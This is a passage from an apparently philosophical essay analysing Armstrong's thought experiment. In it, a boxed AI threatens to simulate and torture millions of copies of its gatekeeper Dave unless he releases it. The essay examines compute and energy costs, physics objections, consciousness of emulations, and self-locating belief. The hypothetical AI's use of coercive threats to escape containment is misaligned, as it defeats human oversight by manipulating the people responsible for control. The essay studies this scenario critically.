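The times in the last row measure a share of the machine's capacity, and no copy could finish a thousand years that fast. Each moment of a person's experience depends on the one before, so the simulator can't split one copy's thousand years among many processors and run them side by side. If the emulation advances in steps of a millisecond, a thousand years takes $3\times10^{13}$ steps, one after another. At a billionth of a second per step, the AI would need about nine hours to carry out the thousand-year sentence, much longer than Dave takes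 to read the message.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site could simulate the whole punishment in a year by about 2031 on the low estimate of the computing power a brain requires, or by about 2037 on the high one. The 2037 date is hard to believe without far more efficient chips, because at today's efficiency the site would draw about 340 terawatts, many times humanity's total power use.

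### Memory

On present computers, memory is a tighter constraint than processing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 1.1 million of them have 88 petabytes in total. At 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes per brain, that is enough for about 34 to 68 separate Daves. On the low estimate of the brain's computation, the same chips could perform the operations for 11 million Daves in real time. Bostrom says memory is no tighter a constraint than processing power, which may be true of a posthuman computer.

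A brain simulation can need more memory than is available. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synaptic weight in his simulation, so he regenerated its anatomy at every time step. Moving data can also be slower than calculating with it, which leaves processors idle. The times in the table assume that the simulator has solved both problems.

Simulating many copies of one person can take far less memory than simulating as many different people. Three million Daves start with the same synapses, so the simulator can store those once and record only how each copy differs. The differences would be small after five minutes, but over a thousand years of separate experience they would grow until each copy needed a full brain's worth of memory. This is another reason long punishments would take more computing resources than short trials.

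### What makes runs cheaper

The biggest saving comes from branching. The copies have identical experiences up to the choice, so the simulator can run the five minutes once, save the state of the program and start as many continuations from it as it likes. One run takes $3\times10^{16}$ to $3\times10^{19}$ operations, or thirty seconds to eight hours' work for a single H100 if it had the memory. (Whether five minutes computed once and branched three million ways gives Dave as much reason to think he is a copy as three million separate runs depends on how one counts identical experiences.)

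If the program is deterministic and every copy receives the same input, every copy makes the same choice, so three million runs reveal no more than one. To learn more, the simulator has to vary the scenario or add some randomness. A simulator that wanted to learn how someone behaves would therefore run a million different evenings of about four hours each, computing each one from the point where it departs from the rest. That would take Colossus 2 between 22 minutes and 15 days.

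Simulating Dave's surroundings need not add much computation. Bostrom estimates that human senses take in at most about $10^{8}$ bits a second, so everything Dave sees, hears and feels in five minutes would fit in less than four gigabytes. The simulator has to produce convincing input at that rate, but it can leave out whatever Dave isn't looking at. Bostrom compares this with video games that draw only what the player can see and invent the landscape as the player reaches it. Since the simulator can read the copy's brain, it could anticipate where he is about to look. If he noticed something odd, it could delete the memory or rerun the moment from a saved state.

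Bostrom doubts that anyone knows how much computation a simulator would save by modelling background characters in less detail, or whether something could behave exactly like a human being without having experiences. Simulating Dave would take almost no computation for other people, because he is alone in the room and talking only to the AI, which can repeat its own lines.

The AI can also end runs early. It has threatened only the copies that refuse to release it, so it can stop simulating a copy once that copy agrees. If 99 per cent agree, the punishment takes a hundredth of the computation it would take if they all refused.

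Bostrom also mentions that a simulator could save computation by skipping parts of a simulated life and filling the gaps with false memories. An AI could torture a copy for a few hours and then give it the memory of a thousand years of torture. That would be horrible for the copy, but it would not be a thousand years of suffering, so an AI that Dave knows to be truthful could hardly use it to keep its word.

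### What makes them dearer

Dave's five minutes are unusually easy to simulate. If he phoned a colleague for advice, the simulator would have to supply the colleague too, and fully simulating a second person would double the computation. Computers can also add to it. Bostrom thinks a simulation can mostly fill in the microscopic world when somebody looks, but he makes an exception for devices that people build to exploit it reliably, and a simulation may have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements. If the copy of Dave ran a long calculation on his terminal and checked the answer by hand, the simulator would have to do the calculation too.

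The length of each run matters far more than either. Some versions of the argument, including Alexander's, have a superintelligence judge people on how they lived. Eighty years is more than eight million times as long as five minutes, so judging a person's character this way would take far more computation than judging a single decision. A million runs of one whole life would take $2.5\times10^{29}$ to $2.5\times10^{32}$ operations, or 7 to 7,000 years on Colossus 2. Those figures leave out any reward or punishment afterwards, as well as the family, neighbours and strangers who would have to be convincing for eighty years.

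### Objections from physics

Several physicists have argued that simulations of our world are impossible. The most detailed calculation is by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He starts from the *Bekenstein bound*, a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$, the limit is

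$$I_{\max}=\frac{2\pi ER}{\hbar c\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. He then charges $kT\ln2$ for each bit, at the 2.7 degrees above absolute zero of empty space. The first three rows below are Vazza's. The other two apply his energy charge to one brain, first with all the information that the bound allows and then with only the data for an emulation.

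| What the simulator represents | Bits | Minimum energy to write them down once, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, at the smallest scale physics recognises | $3.5\times10^{124}$ | $8.9\times10^{101}$ |
| The Earth, at the same scale | $9.8\times10^{74}$ | $2.6\times10^{52}$ |
| The Earth, at low resolution | $1.7\times10^{51}$ | $4.3\times10^{28}$ |
| One brain, at the smallest scale | $2.5\times10^{42}$ | $6.5\times10^{19}$ |
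| One brain, at 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes | $1$ to $2\times10^{16}$ | Less than $10^{-6}$ |

The whole universe could not be simulated, because that would take more energy than the roughly $3\times10^{71}$ joules it contains. To simulate the Earth at full detail, a simulator would have to convert a whole cluster of stars into energy, and use roughly as much again at every time step.

The third case looks more affordable, since the Sun radiates that much energy in about two minutes, but here Vazza's objection is speed. Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of about $10^{17}$ electronvolts, and such particles can pass right through the planet. He infers that a simulation has to resolve their wavelength, about $10^{-21}$ centimetres, everywhere inside the Earth, and has to advance in steps of $4\times10^{-32}$ seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that known physics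 allows, would take between $4.2\times10^{13}$ and $3\times10^{15}$ seconds to simulate one second. That is 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, apparently through a slip in converting the seconds.)

Bostrom replies that calculations like this miss the point, because a simulator has to produce the detector's readings but can leave out the neutrino. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Their companion essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, raises the same objection to several other physicists' arguments. Michio Kaku, for instance, dismissed the simulation hypothesis because modeling just the atoms in a goldfish bowl would take about $10^{25}$ units of information.

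At the end of the journal version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Vazza grants that simulating a single brain, with everything else as a detailed hallucination, poses no obvious problem for computing. But he thinks the trouble returns once several people share a world, because keeping their experiences consistent soon requires a model of the planet down to very small scales. Edge and Brown rightly answer that he asserts this escalation without showing it, though they don't work out how much computing it would take to keep faked readings consistent across many laboratories and many years. The dispute hardly matters for Dave, who has only five minutes at a terminal and no physics instruments whose readings would need faking.

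Other objections also concern whole worlds. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that nobody could simulate the universe at full scale from within it. In *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (2014), Beane and colleagues looked for signs that space is a grid of points, which might show up in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. Their test could detect one crude method of simulating a universe, but a simulator that invented one man's surroundings would not need a grid.

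Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin's 2017 result is closer to a limit on what any classical computer could do. They showed that, for certain quantum systems, a standard simulation method would need more memory to simulate a few hundred electrons than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. Bostrom answers that a simulator could use quantum computers or fake the results. The difficulty would apply to simulating a person only if thinking depended on quantum systems of that kind.

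How much of Vazza's physics applies to Dave also depends on how finely a faithful copy must reproduce his brain. If it had to reproduce his brain at the smallest scale, writing down a single instant would take more than half the electricity the world generates in a year. If synapses are enough, writing it down would take negligible energy. Proteins and glial cells, which an emulation may or may not have to include, fall somewhere between those extremes. Physics therefore gives no reason to think that simulating one person is impossible, unless minds depend on details far finer than neuroscientists usually suppose.

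Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, applies to every run, however small. If each operation erases a thousand bits at room temperature, carrying out Armstrong's full threat would need at least 8 to 8,000 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station could supply in between eight hours and a year. Present hardware is about 400,000 times less efficient. Epoch AI puts the power draw of Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which works out to about a trillionth of a joule per operation. At that rate, carrying out the threat would use between a tenth of the world's yearly electricity and a century's worth of it.

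Extreme efficiency might defeat the simulator's purpose. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) discusses the idea that your chance of being a particular mind is proportional to the energy of the computation behind it. In its example, a billion simulations each use a millionth of a brain's energy, so together they still have a thousand times the weight of the original. The margin is thinner with three million copies. If each used less than about seven millionths of a watt, together they would have less weight than Dave's own 20-watt brain. The idea is speculative, and a simulator concerned about it could deliberately use more electricity than the computation needs.

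### Cheap is not free

Computers can't do anything else while they run Dave. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest AI sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build. If a site like Colossus 2 cost \$40 billion and lasted five years, and its electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a day of its time would cost about \$25 million. Replaying Dave's five minutes three million times would then cost between \$24,000 and \$24 million. The thousand-year punishments would cost between \$2.5 trillion and \$2,500 trillion, and the upper figure is more than twenty times the world's annual economic output.

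So an AI with the resources of 2026 and a working emulation of Dave could judge him many times over but could not carry out the threatened punishment. A shorter punishment might be enough, since most people would do a great deal to avoid an hour of torture. An hour for each copy would take only twelve times as much computation as the replay.

Carrying out the whole threat would take a negligible share of a planet-sized computer's capacity, but the same operations could run three billion years of human thought. The simulator could use those years for research, happy lives or more copies of itself, and what they could produce doesn't depend on how much computing power it has. It would also have to give them up after Dave had already made his choice, when punishing the copies could no longer affect that choice.

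## Whether the copies would be conscious, and how many would count

Premise 3 is that a program that reproduces Dave's brain would have experiences, and that each copy would count separately. If such a program has no experiences, Armstrong's AI could simulate a thousand years of torture without hurting anyone.

### The case for conscious programs

Bostrom relies on a weak form of substrate independence, in which the brain's chemistry can matter to experience. He assumes that neurotransmitters and growth factors affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computation. If, for example, no experience could change without a change in synaptic firing, an emulation that reproduced the firing would also reproduce the experience.

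*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of, provided they match in enough detail to determine how each would behave. (*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) A system's *functional organisation* is its pattern of cause and effect: its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The best-known argument for such a principle is the paper's thought experiment about replacing neurons.

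Chalmers argues that a silicon duplicate of someone's brain would be conscious. He imagines a surgeon turning the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. If the duplicate feels nothing, experience has to end somewhere along the way. If it ends all at once, replacing a single neuron eliminates a rich experience, a break unlike any in the known laws of nature. If it fades, then somebody halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees faint pink at a basketball game where he used to see bright red. But Joe's chips do exactly what his neurons did, so he still judges that the uniforms are dazzling. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes too implausible to accept, though he doesn't regard the argument as a proof.

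In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) proposes an alternative to the two outcomes. Suppose a vivid experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing in Joe's head is a brain, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he has no faded experience to be wrong about. This argument works only if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain-wide patterns, and Mogensen accepts that both assumptions are controversial.

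If Chalmers is right, a head full of chips would be conscious, provided each chip was connected to its neighbours as the neuron it replaced had been. An emulation of Dave, however, would be a program whose simulated neurons took turns on shared processors. To conclude that the emulation would also be conscious, a functionalist has to add that the physical arrangement of the hardware doesn't matter, which some theories of consciousness deny.

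### Views on which a computer feels nothing

A simulated brain could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but a simulation would leave out what matters if consciousness depends on something physical underneath. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated hurricane, which makes nothing wet, with a simulated calculator, which really adds the numbers when someone enters 2 + 2 and it shows 4. The calculator's addition survives simulation because addition depends only on how information is processed. Using the hurricane to argue that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious assumes that consciousness depends on something physical instead.

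Biological naturalists defend the second answer. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) explains that, on this view, the present approach to AI will never produce consciousness because it relies on computer chips. It also suggests a milder use for biology, as a guide to which kinds of information processing are crucial to consciousness. In that case, a sufficiently detailed emulation might still be conscious.

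*Integrated information theory* (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, rules out consciousness in ordinary computers on different grounds. As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes it, the theory measures how far a whole system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. The measure applies to the physical machine, whatever program it runs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, but a silicon brain with a structure very like a natural one would be conscious as we are. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues apply the theory to a computer that perfectly simulates another logical system, and argue that the computer need not share that system's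 experience. So a supporter of IIT could agree with Chalmers about the head full of chips and still say that Dave's emulation feels nothing.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject IIT because it allows a system any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological and functional properties. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. This is a serious difficulty for IIT, because an emulation of Dave would complain of pain through a simulation of the same causes that make Dave complain, yet IIT implies that only Dave's complaint would be true.

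If any of these views is right about data-centre chips, nobody suffers in the AI's simulations, and Dave is the original because he has experiences. An unconscious emulation would still type whatever Dave would type, including "I'm conscious, so I can't be a simulation". The AI could therefore still forecast what he will do, but it would have no conscious copies to threaten.

Dave can be no more confident that he is the original than he is in the theory behind that belief. If he thinks it 10 per cent likely that emulations are conscious, and his own existence gives him no reason to change that figure, then his credence in being a copy can't exceed 10 per cent, however many copies the AI runs. Whether his existence does give him such a reason depends on how self-locating beliefs work. Even 10 per cent, though far below 99.9999 per cent, is a large chance of a thousand years of torture.

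A simulator would still have other methods under these theories. On IIT, it could build hardware wired like a brain, though each copy would presumably need its own machine, so copies could no longer share processors efficiently. On the biological view, it could use brains. *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002) distinguishes simulations that run as software from those that tamper with a living brain, for instance through implants that supply a false environment and temporarily override real memories with false ones. A thousand captive brains, each living through Dave's five minutes repeatedly, could complete a million runs in about three and a half days. An AI in a box has no captive brains, so biological naturalism defeats Armstrong's threat, but it doesn't help Dr. Evil, because his duplicate isn't a program.

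### The fidelity dilemma

A behavioural model of Dave needs little computing power, but it may not be conscious, and so may be unable to suffer or wonder who it is. An emulation, which may be conscious, needs far more computing power. Several other designs look as though they might be conscious without needing as much.

The simplest copy is a table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) accepts that a table could match a system's outward behaviour completely, but argues that consciousness probably also depends on the internal mechanisms, including how they would respond if somebody interfered with them. A complete table would also be enormous, because there are about $10^{1431}$ possible thousand-character messages using only letters and spaces, and each would need an entry. A table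 for one threat in one wording needs a single entry, but it covers so little that hardly anyone would take it for a person.

The AI might instead emulate Dave's five minutes once, record every state of the program, and play the recording three million times. Under Kanai and Ma's definition of running a computation, the replays would add no copies. The definition requires the physical states to follow the program across a range of possible inputs, and a recording follows it only along the one path that actually happened.

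A language model that imitates Dave is harder to classify. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in rival theories of consciousness. For current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They present these results to show how much the assumptions matter, and the results don't provide a usable probability that the imitation of Dave would be conscious.

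Even if the language model had experiences, they needn't resemble Dave's. An actor playing a man under torture is conscious but may not be in any discomfort. Bostrom and Shulman would allow well-off digital minds to play suffering characters, unless the performer's "method acting" creates an internal model of the character that itself suffers. An AI that reasoned about Dave in enough detail might therefore create a conscious being without meaning to.

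A coarse emulation, which simulated clusters of neurons instead of single cells, would also take less computation than a full one. Chandaria and colleagues use the term *critical level* for the coarsest description that keeps everything consciousness depends on. Nobody knows where that level lies. Chalmers thinks simulating single neurons is probably detailed enough for consciousness, and that a coarser simulation might be too. If Neal is right that near-perfect prediction requires simulating a person's thoughts in detail, a simulator that needed near-perfect forecasts might have to create a conscious person. A simulator that needed only 80 per cent accuracy could use simple data such as bowling scores instead.

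The AI could also combine the two methods. It could use a model that needs little compute to predict that Dave will refuse, then start an emulation just after the refusal, with a memory of having refused. That would give it a victim without replaying the choice. But no copy would ever face the choice, so if Dave knew of the plan, he could be sure while deciding that he was the original. To make him doubt this, the AI would have to simulate the minutes before the choice as well. Those minutes take about a hundred-millionth as much compute as the punishment, so leaving them out would save almost nothing.

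### One experience or a million

Suppose two brains are in the same conscious state and are identical down to the last atom. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are two experiences or one. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel the same. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one, which both brains produce.

Bostrom defends Duplication. He argues that if Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so suffering would be no reason to avoid making one. He also thinks the cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible human brain state occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

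Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in such a universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe where 2.7 is correct, some observers will still measure 3.1 by chance. We can trust our reading because such mistakes are rare. But under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so the mistaken readings are no rarer than the correct ones.

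Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons exchange them piece by piece until each is where the other was. You never crossed the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that two separate streams of experience can exist throughout, regardless of which lump of matter we call which brain. I think Bostrom's moral argument is the strongest of the set because it doesn't depend on cosmology.

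If two separate computers produce two experiences, then splitting one computer into two must create the second experience at some step. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Someone first imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, then slides a thin insulating sheet along that plane, and finally pulls the two halves apart. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and neither does moving halves that are already insulated. The second experience must therefore begin when the insulation goes in, which lets each half behave differently from the other if its input changes.

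This answers a participant in the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* who doubted that two identical runs could be better than one run on transistors twice the size. Two computers can respond independently, but the two halves of a larger transistor can't.

Some arrangements fall between one experience and two. If an engineer doubles each component but rejoins the outputs immediately, there is still one experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have any. As the separate stretches of circuitry grow longer, fragments of a second experience appear. Unreliable components can also produce a fraction of an experience. Suppose each component follows its rule only 99 per cent of the time, but by luck the whole program runs without an error. If the components become less and less reliable, eventually there is only random noise that happens to mimic the program.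 Bostrom sees no plausible place for a sharp cut-off, so he concludes that the quantity of experience can be a fraction, such as 0.85 of a mind. Pain would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. This would make little difference to Dave, since three million copies at 0.85 each still come to 2.55 million.

How the AI organises its computation matters much more. The table counts the simulated experiences during the five minutes before the choice.

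| How the AI computes the five minutes | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Three million independent runs, exactly alike | 3 million | 1 |
| One run, branched three million ways afterwards | 1 | 1 |
| Three million independent runs, each noticeably different | 3 million | 3 million |

Branching saves the AI the most computation, but it also leaves the AI without most of its copies at the moment that matters, because even on Duplication a single run produces a single experience until it branches. Someone who counts present experiences would say that Dave could be either the man at the terminal or one simulated man, so the odds that he is simulated fall from overwhelming to even.

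Unification would also reduce the total punishment. Copies that remain identical all make the same choice and then undergo the same torture, so their experiences differ from Dave's once the torture begins, but not from one another's. Three million thousand-year sentences would count as one, which is still a terrible threat. The AI could restore the full number by giving each copy a slightly different itch, provided it then computed each one separately.

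Many people who reject Unification still feel that identical copies add little. Wei Dai illustrates this with a puzzle in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that you live in a simulation with 100 identical copies running in step, and that the money to run them has nearly run out. You can either have 99 shut down and keep one for certain, or accept a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average one copy survives either way, yet Dai prefers the certain option and suspects most people would too. Dai uses the term "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that losing some copies matters little as long as one lives on.

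That intuition is about survival, and it may not apply to pain. Suppose the choice were between torturing one of the 100 copies for certain and a 1 per cent chance of torturing all of them in exactly the same way. If identical experiences count only once, the gamble is a hundred times better. Someone who does not think the gamble is better probably wants to keep something in existence, and does not believe that a hundred identical agonies count as only one.

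### Three reasons to care about a copy

Bostrom's arguments about the quantity of experience don't settle questions of personal identity. One person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience. Whether a copy of Dave *is* Dave affects only one of the reasons Dave might have for worrying about the copy.

That reason is concern for his own survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke with his memories and character. They couldn't both be him, because they were two people. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and a double success could hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of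 overlapping links of memory, intention and character between a person and whoever comes later, and one person can have such links to more than one later person.

A copy has this relation to Dave as he was five minutes before the choice, when its program starts. The Dave now at the keyboard is on another branch. Parfit compared a similar position to taking a sleeping pill that will erase one's memory of the last half-hour before sleep. During that half-hour, the person would still care about waking in pain, even though they will not remember having done so. Parfit also held that the continuity could have any cause, so even a Dave reconstructed from records might qualify to the extent that his memories were right. Bostrom and Shulman likewise think that an emulation can amount to survival, much like waking from a coma. Someone who thinks that survival requires the same living brain will regard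 the copies as other people.

If the copies are conscious, torturing them is terrible whether they are continuations of Dave, duplicates with no claim to be him, or invented strangers. This gives Dave a reason for concern that doesn't depend on any theory of identity. On Duplication, the reason grows in proportion to the number of copies. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two minds deserve equal moral weight. On this proposal, Dave's likeness to a copy is a reason to care about it, and he would still have that reason after finding out which one he was.

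Dave may also fear for himself, because he may be a copy. This is the only reason that can move Dr. Evil, who doesn't care about duplicates. It doesn't matter to Dr. Evil whether the duplicate and the original are the same person, because if he is the duplicate, he will feel the pain himself. Of the three reasons, only this one depends on self-locating belief. If somebody proved to Dave that he was the original, he would stop fearing for himself, but the other two reasons would remain, because the copies would suffer just as much and, on Parfit's view, would be just as closely related to him.

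## How likely you are to be one of the copies

Premise 4 is that a person in Dave's position should think he is very likely a copy. The most careful argument for it concerns Dr. Evil and his single duplicate.

According to Elga's indifference principle, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A possible world is a complete way everything could be. A *centred world* is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it also specifies who you are and what time it is. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in states that feel exactly alike.

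The case of a man called O'Leary shows why this is tempting. He is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, when he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he can't infer the time from remembering no earlier waking, because he would remember none at two either. Dr. Evil likewise can't use his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind to work out whether he is the duplicate, because the duplicate has them too.

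### Al, the coin and the coma

O'Leary's case shows that Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is the duplicate, but not that his credence should be exactly one half. To prove the exact figure, Elga imagines a man called Al, who goes to bed knowing that researchers will duplicate him and his surroundings while he sleeps. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in states that feel exactly alike.

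Elga then adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al however it lands, so the toss can't affect how likely Al should think it that he is the original. It does split his two possible predicaments into four. Write $H$ and $T$ for heads and tails, $A$ for "I am Al" and $D$ for "I am the duplicate". The proof rests on three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

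1. $P(H)=0.1$. Al knew the coin's chance of heads, and waking tells him nothing new about the toss.
2. $P(H\mid HA \text{ or } TA)=0.1$. If Al found out that he was the original, he would learn nothing about the coin, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
3. $P(H\mid HA \text{ or } TD)=0.1$. If Al found out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent.

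By the definition of conditional probability, claims 2 and 3 give

$$\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TA)}=\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TD)}=0.1,$$

so $P(TA)=P(TD)$. Claim 1 gives tails a probability of 0.9, so each of these is 0.45. Putting 0.45 into claim 2 gives $P(HA)=0.05$, which leaves 0.05 for $HD$. Al's credence in being Al is therefore $0.05+0.45$, or exactly one half.

Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another story. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but now they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the information in claim 3. Before he fell asleep, Al gave heads a credence of 10 per cent. Elga thinks he has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss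 since, so his credence should still be 10 per cent.

Elga argues that the man who wakes cannot rely on his memory of being Al to conclude that the coin landed heads. If he could, Al would be able to predict before going to sleep that whoever woke would be justifiably confident of heads, even though the coin lands tails nine times in ten.

### Objections to the proof

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the defence of claim 3 is circular. Al went to sleep certain that he was Al. He wakes unsure of it, in a situation where who he is depends entirely on how the coin landed. What his waking tells him about the coin therefore depends on how likely he already thinks it that he is Al. Let $a$ be the credence he would have in being Al if both men woke. Bayes' theorem then gives

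$$P(H\mid HA\text{ or }TD)=\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a+0.9\,(1-a)}.$$

If $a$ is one half, the result is 10 per cent, as Elga says. If Al leans towards trusting his memories and sets $a$ at 0.9, the result is 50 per cent. Only a value of one half gives 10 per cent, so claim 3 is true only if Al already divides his credence evenly, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the circularity disappears if he assumes claim 3 without defending it, provided the claim is plausible to someone who hasn't already accepted indifference. They agree, but don't find claim 3 plausible on its own. They still think indifference is a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either identity, and deny only that logic compels anyone to adopt it.

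Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, but many people see no reason to switch because two doors are left. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* gives the general lesson that when we learn something, we also learn that we learned it rather than something else we might have learned. The host's choice of door depends on where the car is, and in the coma story the researchers' choice of whom to wake depends on the coin. So Al can't assume that waking leaves his view of the coin unchanged. How far his view should move depends on $a$, which brings back the objection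 by Azhar and colleagues.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to putting a number on Al's doubt. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, he distinguishes *risk*, where we don't know the outcome but have good reason to give it a particular probability, from *uncertainty*, where we have no such reason. A bet on a fair roulette wheel is risky, while the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain, and that in the coma story this makes the coin uncertain too. He compares Al with Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses in a race but knows that Mack rolled a fair die to choose which one to bet on. When Jane hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die matched the winning horse, and Weatherson thinks the die roll should now be uncertain for her too.

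Defenders of Elga reply that the influence runs the other way. If Mack had used a die that nearly always picks the first horse, the news that he had won would be good evidence that the first horse had won, even for someone who knew nothing about racing. This seems right for Jane, but it doesn't show that Al starts with a sharp probability.

Weatherson instead represents Dr. Evil's credence by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1, and gives both identities the same range. When there are more than two candidates, he requires the range to treat them all alike. If Dave may take seriously a view on which he is probably the original, he must take equally seriously a view on which he is probably copy number 17. So Weatherson's objection would stop the AI from telling Dave that the odds are exactly three million to one, but it wouldn't allow Dave to be confident that he is the original.

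### Known copies and threatened copies

To show what his restriction to a single possible world allows, Elga repeats a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats" is supplying all their experiences. Someone who merely imagines being a brain in a vat has no good reason to wonder whether he is one, but the maintenance man does if he is confident that some of those brains feel exactly as he does. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one of them.

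Armstrong puts Dave in the maintenance man's position by assuming that the AI is trustworthy. If Dave is certain that the AI makes $N$ copies, Elga's indifference principle gives him a credence of $N/(N+1)$ in being one of them. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, but a real person who received such a message would have only a threat. They would have to divide their credence between a world that contains the copies and a world that doesn't, and Elga's principle doesn't apply to that division.

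Let $q$ be the probability that the AI makes $N$ copies of Dave, judged before he takes into account that he might be one of them. With probability $1-q$ it makes none. Many philosophers who work on self-locating belief think Dave's credence in being a copy can be much higher than $q$, even though he can't be a copy unless the AI makes copies.

### Sleeping Beauty

Their reasons come from a puzzle about memory loss. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and the wakings feel alike. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

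*Halfers* answer one half. They argue that she knew the coin was fair and that she would wake whatever happened, so she learns nothing new about the toss by waking. *Thirders* answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of her wakings would follow heads. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) sets out both arguments and notes that the debate continues.

*Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (Meacham 2008) compares three positions on what Beauty should think when she wakes, and again if she then learns that it is Monday.

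| Position | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Adam Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (David Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer (Meacham) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last column matters because the researchers could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. They wake Beauty on Monday however it lands. A follower of Lewis who knows that it is Monday must then give a credence of two thirds to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Elga's argument for one third avoids this result by starting from the premise that heads and tails are equally likely if Beauty knows that it is Monday. Before she knows the day, she should therefore think "Monday and heads" exactly as likely as "Monday and tails". By the indifference principle, "Monday and tails" is as likely as "Tuesday and tails". All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only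 one includes heads.

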